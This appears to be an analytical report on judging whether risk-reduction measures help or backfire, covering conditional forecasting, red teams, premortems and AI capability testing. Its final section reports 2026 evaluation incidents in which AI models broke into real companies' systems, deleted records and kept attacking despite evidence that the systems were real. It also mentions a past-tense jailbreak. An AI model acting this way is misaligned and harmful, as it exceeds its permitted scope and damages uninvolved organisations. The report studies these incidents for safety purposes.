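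Conditional forecasts solve this problem. The forecast "few cases with distancing, many without" is correct whatever the government does in response. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works when the condition separates the forecast from the outcome. In the simplest case, the forecast can affect the outcome only by changing the policy, and the policy and the outcome have no hidden common cause. The warning example doesn't meet the second requirement unless forecasters also know about the warning.

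Even then, rewarding forecasters for accuracy can give them a reason to lie, and Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules do not prevent this. Suppose, in an invented case, that the chance of a disaster is 40% under policy X and 95% under policy Y, and that a government will pick whichever policy has the lower forecast. The forecaster loses points equal to the square of the error in the forecast for the chosen policy. An honest forecaster reports both figures, the government picks X, and the expected loss is 0.24. A dishonest one reports 99% for X and 95% for Y. The government then picks Y, so the false forecast for X is never tested, and the expected loss falls to less than 0.05.

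Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to reward the forecaster partly for how well things turn out, so that it no longer benefits from steering the government towards a disaster. The other is to replace the usual score with an unbiased estimate of how far the forecast is from the probabilities it brought about.

### Which questions are worth asking?

Researchers have mostly used conditional forecasts to find early signs of danger rather than to judge policies. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts) for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and named events before that date, each at least 10% likely, that would change that forecast a lot. The researchers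 turned these suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters made quick forecasts on these questions and more careful ones on a selection.

The researchers scored each question by how much its answer would be expected to change a person's forecast. Let p be the current probability of extinction and q the probability after learning the answer. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are:

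D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The value of the information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. Dividing this by the entropy of the extinction question, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

For example, a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 2%. Some event has a 20% chance of happening. The forecast would rise to 6% if it happened and fall to 1% if it didn't. Learning whether the event happens would remove about 8% of the forecaster's uncertainty. An event that would change the forecast greatly but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score.

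On average, the new questions about events by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular AI questions on forecasting websites that covered the same period (p = .025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The popular questions were easy to beat because people had chosen them for being interesting rather than as signs of extinction. They included one on robot football and another on language models playing chess.

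The score doesn't measure direction. In the warning example, learning whether governments had adopted the policy would remove about 1.8% of a forecaster's uncertainty. Only two of the 23 questions that superforecasters scored in the study would remove more. The policy question would therefore have ranked among the best signs available, and a reader who took the policy for a cause would have concluded that it was dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal, or ask their interviewees whether they were.

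A "yes" to some of the questions could also mean more than one thing. The 11 concerned experts who gave forecasts thought the most informative question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no aligned AGI, meaning an AI with broadly human-level abilities that passes tests of its goals. The answer would remove 14.7% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.4% for the superforecasters. But the answer would also be "yes" if nobody had built AGI, which would presumably make extinction by AI less likely.

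Some forecasters at first gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their other answers. For example, a person might put extinction at 1%, the chance of some event at 30%, and extinction given that event at 5%. The chance of both happening would then be 30% of 5%, or 1.5%, which is higher than the 1% given for extinction overall. Researchers can catch this mistake with simple arithmetic, but it is a reason to doubt forecasts on more complicated questions. The study is also small, and nobody can check whether the informative questions really were informative until events start to decide them in 2030.

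### AI and man-made epidemics

In their work on biological weapons, researchers at the same institute have come closer to asking about policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that forecasts matter so much in this field because there have been practically no sophisticated modern biological attacks to learn from, whereas analysts of computer attacks have decades of incidents.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert's answers were:

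| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows come close to a direct estimate of a policy's effect. They hold AI's abilities fixed, which removes one important common cause, since governments are more likely to demand safeguards when AI is more dangerous. But other common causes remain. For example, a world that agrees on compulsory screening may also be better at preventing epidemics in other ways, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is so large that the safeguards would probably still appear protective after correcting for such causes, but it is a poor guide to how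 much they would help.

The 1.5% forecast has a similar problem. If AI matched virologists by early 2026, it had probably improved quickly at other things too. The forecast therefore reflects rapid progress in general, and blocking that one ability would not necessarily bring the risk back to 0.3%.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But a test by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This met the condition in the experts' forecasts, which, taken at face value, now implied a risk of 1.5%.

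In practice, forecasters don't seem to have moved that far. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts some months later for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the respondents' median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the group was different and the definition slightly broader, but it suggests that people may be poor at predicting how they will react to a discovery.

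The main purpose of that survey was to predict the results of an experiment on the effect of AI itself. An organisation called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. It randomly chose which novices could use AI models as well as the internet, so the result estimates an interventional probability.

| Share of novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
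|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the AI group did slightly worse. The difference was about five people against four, which could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that AI hindered anyone. But the typical forecast was much too high, and the forecasters who knew most about viruses were the least accurate. The trial used AI models from the summer of 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

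When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, their median forecast for a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The forecasters also gave a forecast for the case where a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Their median rose only to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success rates to roughly double the risk. A cheap trial of this kind can correct beliefs about one step in a causal path, but estimating the effect on catastrophic risk still takes judgement.

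The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the results for May and June 2026, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

A forecast that risk would be four-fifths lower if AI progressed slowly does not show that a policy of slowing AI down would cut the risk by that much. AI could progress slowly because the research turns out to be difficult, investors lose interest, or governments hold it back, and the risk may be very different in each case. A slowdown policy could even raise the risk if only careful companies obeyed it.

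The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some respondents expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe could happen. If they are right, AI policy will resemble the warning example, and a paired forecast about such a restriction could easily give the wrong direction for its effect on risk.

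### Very small numbers and very distant dates

All these forecasts involve tiny probabilities, which makes them hard to check. Distinguishing a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 0.2% would take about 18,000 years of observations, so no forecaster's record can show that they are able to make distinctions this fine.

People's estimates of the risk also differ by far more than any policy is likely to change it. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If one group answered for a world with a policy and another for a world without it, the difference between their answers would mostly reflect who was in which group. The same people need to answer both questions, and they may find it easier to estimate the proportion by which the policy would change the risk.

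The way analysts combine the answers can also reverse the apparent direction of a policy's effect. Suppose that three forecasters put a risk at 1%, 3% and 4% without a policy and, in the same order, at 2%, 1% and 5% with it. Two of the three think the policy raises the risk, yet the median falls from 3% to 2% and the average doesn't change. Analysts should therefore calculate each person's difference before they summarise the group. McCaslin and colleagues did this with their scores for informativeness, and they warn that group averages sometimes give quite different results.

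A separate problem is that there is little evidence about how accurate forecasts are over many decades. Most forecasting research covers questions that are resolved within two years. Karger and colleagues suggest a partial solution called reciprocal scoring. Researchers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. The teams get their scores within days, even on a question about 2100. Because they can't easily collude, each team's best strategy should be to estimate the true answer carefully and assume that the other team will do the same. In short-term tests, these forecasts were often about as accurate as ordinary ones.

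The method works for policies too. Each team estimates how much a policy would change a risk if a government implemented it immediately, and predicts the other team's estimate. Karger and colleagues define the result as the risk without the policy minus the risk with it, so a positive number means the policy lowers the risk. Their printed equation reverses the two terms, so anyone who used it as printed would get the direction of every effect wrong.

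They admit that two teams may agree because they share a mistake. The laboratory trial shows how this could happen. Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists all expected AI to help novices, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded anyone who predicted their median of 27%. Researchers could find the mistake in the trial by counting successes, but they can't check a policy's effect on extinction that way.

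### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes using conditional forecasts to decide when to pause AI development. Regulators would run several AI forecasting models inside secure systems at every leading AI company. The models would have access to the company's code, training runs and research notes, and would continually estimate the probability of specific disasters if the company carried on as planned. If the probability rose above a set level, the regulator would pause the work. The company could resume once the estimated risk from resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. Abaluck thinks this could identify a danger before anyone has demonstrated it, whereas most current rules apply only after a model shows a dangerous ability.

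According to Abaluck, the best AI forecasters roughly matched the median member of the public but still trailed superforecasters. He would therefore test them against people first, on frequent events such as release dates and benchmark scores. This would show whether inside information helps. Regulators would learn much less about forecasts of disasters, because when a forecast is high enough to trigger a pause, the pause prevents the event that would have tested it.

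One of his examples is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people within a year, given that OpenAI releases a future model without extra biological safeguards. A company would be more likely to do that if its own tests had shown the model to be harmless. An accurate forecaster would therefore give a low probability, even if releasing the model would be dangerous on present evidence. Asking what would happen if the company released the model today, whatever its tests had shown, would avoid this problem, but the answer would be a forecast about an intervention and much harder to score.

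Abaluck's trigger also depends on the level of the risk, not on how much a pause would change it. Suppose the risk is 3% if a company continues and 4% if it pauses, because a less careful rival would take the lead. A trigger set at 2% would then require a pause that raised the risk. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of each possible rule's effects are more relevant to a decision. But he expects those forecasts to depend heavily on the details of the rule, and he thinks a regulator can at least learn from the simpler forecasts that some action is needed.

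## Do red teams find the harms that planners miss?

Forecasters who share a mistaken belief will agree, so their agreement can't reveal the mistake. Organisations sometimes look for such mistakes with a red team, which here means people assigned to argue against an analysis or a plan. (In computer security, the term usually means people who attack a system to test it.) Psychologists have run experiments on several kinds of red team, but in most of them they counted the objections people raised or measured how much people's confidence fell, and in few could they check whether the critics were right.

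### Assigned critics and sincere ones

In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each proposed saint, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells the story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

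In a company or a government, a devil's advocate attacks a proposal and its supporters have to answer. Charles Schwenk combined the results of experiments on this method in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who didn't.

Nemeth doubted that a person playing a role could have the same effect as someone who really disagreed. She and her students put people in groups of four, separated by partitions, to decide by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All the participants favoured a low sum. Each read messages from the other members, which the researchers had written in advance. In some groups everyone agreed, and in others one member argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had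 asked for it, but the arguments were identical.

People who faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting what they already believed. A planner who answers an assigned critic may therefore become more confident in a harmful measure.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes a follow-up experiment that tested whether it helps if the devil's advocate believes the argument. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any kind of devil's advocate, even one who everybody knew held the assigned view.

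Schwenk and Nemeth could both be right, since an assigned critic may be better than none, and a sincere critic may be better than an assigned one. De Dreu and Weingart also cite research in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion. But Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and solutions, so they don't show that sincere dissent leads to the right answer more often.

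Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to role-players because there is no point in trying to change a role-player's mind. There is also a statistical reason to take sincere dissent more seriously. Suppose that one measure in ten does net harm. A devil's advocate objects to every measure, so an objection leaves the chance of harm at 10%. A colleague who is free to stay silent might object to half of the harmful measures and a tenth of the others, in which case an objection raises the chance of harm to 36%.

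### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to make it easier for people to voice doubts they already have. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. After a team has heard a plan, the leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading one out until the group has recorded them all. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. In the premortem for one military project, a member who had been silent during a long opening meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. Its developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

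Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify its causes correctly by 30%. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants in the 1989 experiment behind this figure gave about 30% more reasons, but the experiment did not assess the quality of those reasons.

Collins also describes an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students went on to propose solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Confidence is a poor measure of success, though, because a method that made people doubt good plans as much as bad ones would get the same result.

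*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) tested the method on a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Among 53 students, a premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than imagining that it had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In another experiment, with 43 students, groups lost no more confidence than individuals, so a planner working alone may get much of the effect.

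An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes, came closer to testing whether the critics were right. The researchers gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a scenario based on a real project to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to find risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. An expert panel judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the serious problems that the original planners had missed. However, because something had gone wrong in the real project, the experiment can't show how many false alarms the same teams would raise about a project that went well.

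There is a little evidence that premortems improve results. In timed field exercises, teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls after a premortem than after standard military planning, and took no longer. But people don't always act on the problems they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten video game teams, which named an average of 17.8 reasons their games might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main worries, but few teams simplified their designs.

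*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies, with 2,345 participants in total, in which premortems reduced overconfidence about sports predictions, health goals and word puzzles. But they also made people more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and did not lead them to do more to improve their results. This bias could hide the harms that matter most here, because people who are asked why a safety measure failed may blame a hostile government or a lack of money and never consider that the measure itself caused the catastrophe. A leader can raise that possibility directly by asking the team to imagine a catastrophe that would not have happened without their measure.

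EFCOG, an association of contractors at US nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and recommended the method as an efficient way to identify risks. Premortems are useful for listing causal paths, but a longer list doesn't show whether the measure's overall effect is harmful.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite theory. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis. The analyst then removes evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well, adds up only the ratings that count against each hypothesis, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks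 whether the result depends on a few doubtful ratings and lists future observations that would confirm or contradict it.

American and British intelligence manuals recommend the method, but few studies had tested whether it worked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly assigned half to receive training and use the method. All 50 had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as the languages he spoke. Probability theory, treating the facts as independent, gave a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe and 31% for the next most likely tribe.

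| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of how useful each fact was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion was sensitive to the assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The method made the analysts' work look more careful but did not noticeably improve their answers. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. The rule is itself questionable, because a hypothesis with four strong pieces of evidence for it and one against it can rank below a hypothesis with no evidence for it and one weak objection.

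The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100%, but on average they came to 177% with the method and 154% without it. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100%, and then averaging them across all 50 analysts, removed 61% of the error and required no training or critics.

A risk analyst could use such a table to compare the hypotheses that a measure raises, lowers or doesn't change the risk. But the method doesn't account for base rates, such as the finding that disappointing medical treatments are more often useless than harmful. An analyst who follows it could easily give too much weight to a vivid story about harm.

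### Two teams with the same evidence

Another approach is to give the same evidence to two teams and compare their conclusions. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let "B" teams of outside experts challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet military power. The best known team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied the Soviet Union's strategic aims. The organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did. The team concluded that the agency had seriously underestimated the threat.

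Several of Team B's claims were badly wrong. It thought the Soviet Union might have 500 Tu-22M bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. It found no evidence that Soviet forces could detect American submarines without using sound, but still suggested that they might already have secretly deployed a system that could. A later CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from those years had tended to exaggerate how fast Soviet nuclear forces were modernising, so Team B was pushing for higher estimates when the existing ones were already too high.

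Pipes argued that his team had corrected a real weakness, because the CIA counted weapons and paid too little attention to how Soviet generals thought about nuclear war. That may be true, but a Senate committee later criticised the exercise for representing only one part of the range of expert opinion. No third team argued that the CIA had overestimated the threat. An organisation that wants to know whether a measure raises or lowers risk should have a team argue each side, and give both teams the same time and evidence.

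### Outside review of dangerous research

A committee with no stake in a project sometimes reviews research that someone could misuse to cause harm. By December 2011, two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That month, an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier later estimated that accidents in such research would cause one pandemic in 33 billion years.

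The board could change its mind when the evidence changed, which is an advantage over a critic with an assigned position. But nobody can tell which recommendation was right. No pandemic has followed from the papers, though one was unlikely even if publishing them was a mistake. The board also got involved only after the experiments were over, when it could affect the risk of misuse but not the risk of an accident during the experiments. A review before the work begins can consider both risks.

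### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance what evidence would move them closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

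Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were researchers, some of them in AI safety, who knew about AI and were concerned about it. They read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
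|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed so much, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

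The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement, most of which events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, would be more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. But the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair.

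Many of the other questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from the development of lethal technologies or an AI's harmful attempts to gain power. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world would change slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

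In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader argued that if a long argument fails to persuade good forecasters, that is strong evidence against it. Another suggested that the concerned group needs longer arguments because it is predicting something unprecedented. The first reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

The collaboration was about the size of a risk and did not test whether any particular measure would raise or lower it. But people who disagree about the size of a risk can agree on everything a measure does and still disagree about whether it is harmful overall. Suppose a measure removes a fifth of the risk from AI but adds a new, independent 0.1% chance of an equally bad catastrophe. On the concerned group's final estimate, the measure cuts the total risk from 20% to about 16.1%. On the sceptics'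 estimate, it raises the total from 0.12% to about 0.20%.

They could also agree on a policy for different reasons. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. A red team judging a measure should therefore debate the measure itself, without assuming it must first settle the level of risk.

### When should a backfire story count?

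A person whose job is to find a way that a measure could cause a catastrophe will nearly always find one. The 2026 list of ways that AI safety work might do harm shows how many such stories people can produce. The fact that an assigned critic has thought of one is therefore hardly any evidence that the measure is harmful, and analysts need a rule for deciding which stories to include in their estimates. A reasonable rule is to admit a story only if the critic provides three things:

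- a causal path from the measure to the catastrophe, with every link stated
- an estimate of the size of the effect, even if it is a wide range
- an observation that would count against the story

Peltzman's theory that safer cars make drivers careless passes this test, because it came with an estimate and a prediction about pedestrian deaths that others could check. Cohen and Einav's results for seat belts later counted against it. Theories that pass are worth investigating, but some will turn out to be wrong. Team B's suggestion about a secret submarine detector fails, because the team treated the lack of evidence for the detector as a possible sign that it existed.

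Suppose a critic of a virus-hunting programme thinks that one field trip in 500 infects a worker with a new virus, and that one such infection in 1,000 starts a pandemic. At 2,000 trips a year, that would mean about four infections and a 0.4% chance of causing a pandemic each year. The programme's planners can compare this chance with the break-even value, and they can also test the workers' blood. If the critic is right, 5,000 trips should produce about ten infections. If reliable tests find none, the infection rate is probably below one in 1,700 trips, which reduces the estimated chance of a pandemic to about 0.12% a year or less. The tests would not check the critic's estimate of how often an infection starts a pandemic.

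The same rule has to apply to stories about benefits. If critics must give an estimate and say what would prove them wrong, while supporters only have to describe how a measure might help, the analysis will favour the measure. Supporters of virus hunting, for instance, should say how many pandemics they expect it to prevent and what result would show that it isn't working.

The rule will sometimes exclude a real danger, because nobody can yet estimate its size or think of an observation that would count against it. Analysts should keep such stories on a separate list, with a note of what is missing, and revisit them when new evidence arrives. If one of them describes an irreversible harm, that can be a good reason to fund research into the missing estimate before going ahead with the measure.

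## Do tests for dangerous AI capabilities lower risk?

AI developers and governments run dangerous-capability evaluations mainly to find dangers before the public can use a model. Several opposed paths lead from these tests to the probability of a catastrophe involving AI:

| Path from testing | Sign |
|---|---|
| A test reveals a danger, and the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back | − |
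| Results give governments evidence for better rules | − |
| A reassuring result creates false assurance | + |
| Developers treat the score as a target | + |
| Testers discover techniques that draw more ability out of a model | + |
| A test goes wrong and harms people outside it | + |

The signs add up to "?", so the direction depends on how strong each path is.

### When a result changes a release

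The best evidence for the first path comes from biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. One was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with stronger protection against theft and new filters for questions about weapons.

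In such cases the tests had left open whether a model was dangerous, and under the company's own rules this uncertainty was a reason for caution. Such rules, called if-then commitments, set out in advance what a company will do if a model reaches some level of ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated their plans for serious risks in 2025. In theirs, Meta said that it would not release a model in its "high" risk category, and OpenAI said that it would halt development at the "critical" level until it had adequate safeguards.

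Without a commitment, a company can easily explain away a worrying result. Anthropic trained two versions of its model Claude Mythos 5, one with and one without exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on tests of how well it behaved. But the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour in an accident later that year. These tests measured behaviour rather than dangerous abilities, but a company could dismiss a small increase in dangerous ability for the same reasons.

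The added safeguards also have to work. Bengio and colleagues found that attempts to get round them succeeded less often than before, but still fairly often. They also say there is limited evidence on how well companies' risk management works in practice. The 2025 tests clearly changed what companies did, but it is less clear how much this reduced the risk.

The evidence that tests lower risk by informing governments is weaker still. Governments rely partly on test results in decisions about AI, and the European Union and California now require large developers to disclose some information about their safety practices. These laws are too recent to know whether they reduce harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act on weak evidence, they may adopt useless or harmful policies, and if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. Better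 tests would help with both problems, but a misleading test could make a government more confident in adopting the wrong policy.

### How much should a pass reassure?

Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test detects 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 4.7%, but a developer who takes a pass as proof of safety will be badly overconfident.

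Whether this overconfidence cancels the test's benefit depends on what the developer would have done without a test. Suppose that it would have taken moderate precautions with every model, and that a dangerous model would then have had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the test, the models it flags get strong safeguards, which reduce that chance to 1%, but the developer relaxes its precautions for the others. The break-even value for the dangerous models that slip through is 8.5%, because

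0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8.5% = 4%.

Testing therefore lowers the risk unless relaxing precautions more than doubles the danger from models the test misses. If the test detects only 30% of dangerous models, the benefit disappears once that danger rises by a third, to about 5.3%.

Nobody knows the detection rate of real tests, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is high. Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer by using shortcuts. Models that score well can also behave badly in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Testers also can't anticipate everything users will try. In another study,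 people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Tests can also exaggerate a danger. By April 2025 an AI model had matched top virologists on a test, yet in the laboratory trial described earlier, novices did no better with AI than without it. The test measured knowledge, but the novices also needed practical skill. A false alarm may do little harm by itself, but a developer who has had several may ignore a real one.

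Outsiders have trouble checking whether a company's published tests support its safety claims. Companies' plans typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, and no standard outside audit checks whether a company has followed its plan. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They also point out that testers' failure to find danger does not mean the danger is small. The result can change with the team's members, instructions, tools and number of attempts. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's statement that it "found no serious risk" unless the company also explains how hard its testers looked.

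Some AI developers and researchers now favour a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. This lets a critic see which claim depends on which test, though it doesn't make the tests more accurate.

### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), encouraged other companies to do the same. Anthropic's first search missed some relevant records. Its fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and reported that a second search, of about 481 million records, had found no others as serious.

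In all four incidents, a Claude model was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve secret information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside company had set up the test environment wrongly and left the connection open. The instructions also did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Models from Meta and Google entered real systems for the same reason. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) identifies the outside company as Irregular, which said the problem in Meta's test was the same one Anthropic had disclosed. Google's incidents happened in May, but Google confirmed them only in September, after a newspaper reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as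 saying it told the affected AI companies in late July and has since fixed the problem.

| Model | What led it to a real system | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It treated the internet as simulated despite strong evidence that it was real | Fifteen outside systems installed malicious software that it had published, and it entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had a similar name to the fictional target, and the model assumed that the exercise included it | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
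| A research model that Anthropic uses internally | It took the real internet for a replica | It entered an outside system, and stopped when it realised that the system was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had been unable to abort its task | It broke into outside organisations' systems |
| Meta's Muse Spark | It reached the internet through Irregular's error | It reportedly made changes inside another company's system |
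| Google's Gemini | The fictional target had the same name as a real company | It entered three companies' systems, and stopped when it realised that they were real |

Gemini took no information from the companies, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but the models harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test.

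Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and gave it clearer evidence that the environment was real, it kept attacking, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic called this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The internal research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

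Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Testers normally switch such filters off to see everything a model can do, so a test can be more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model.

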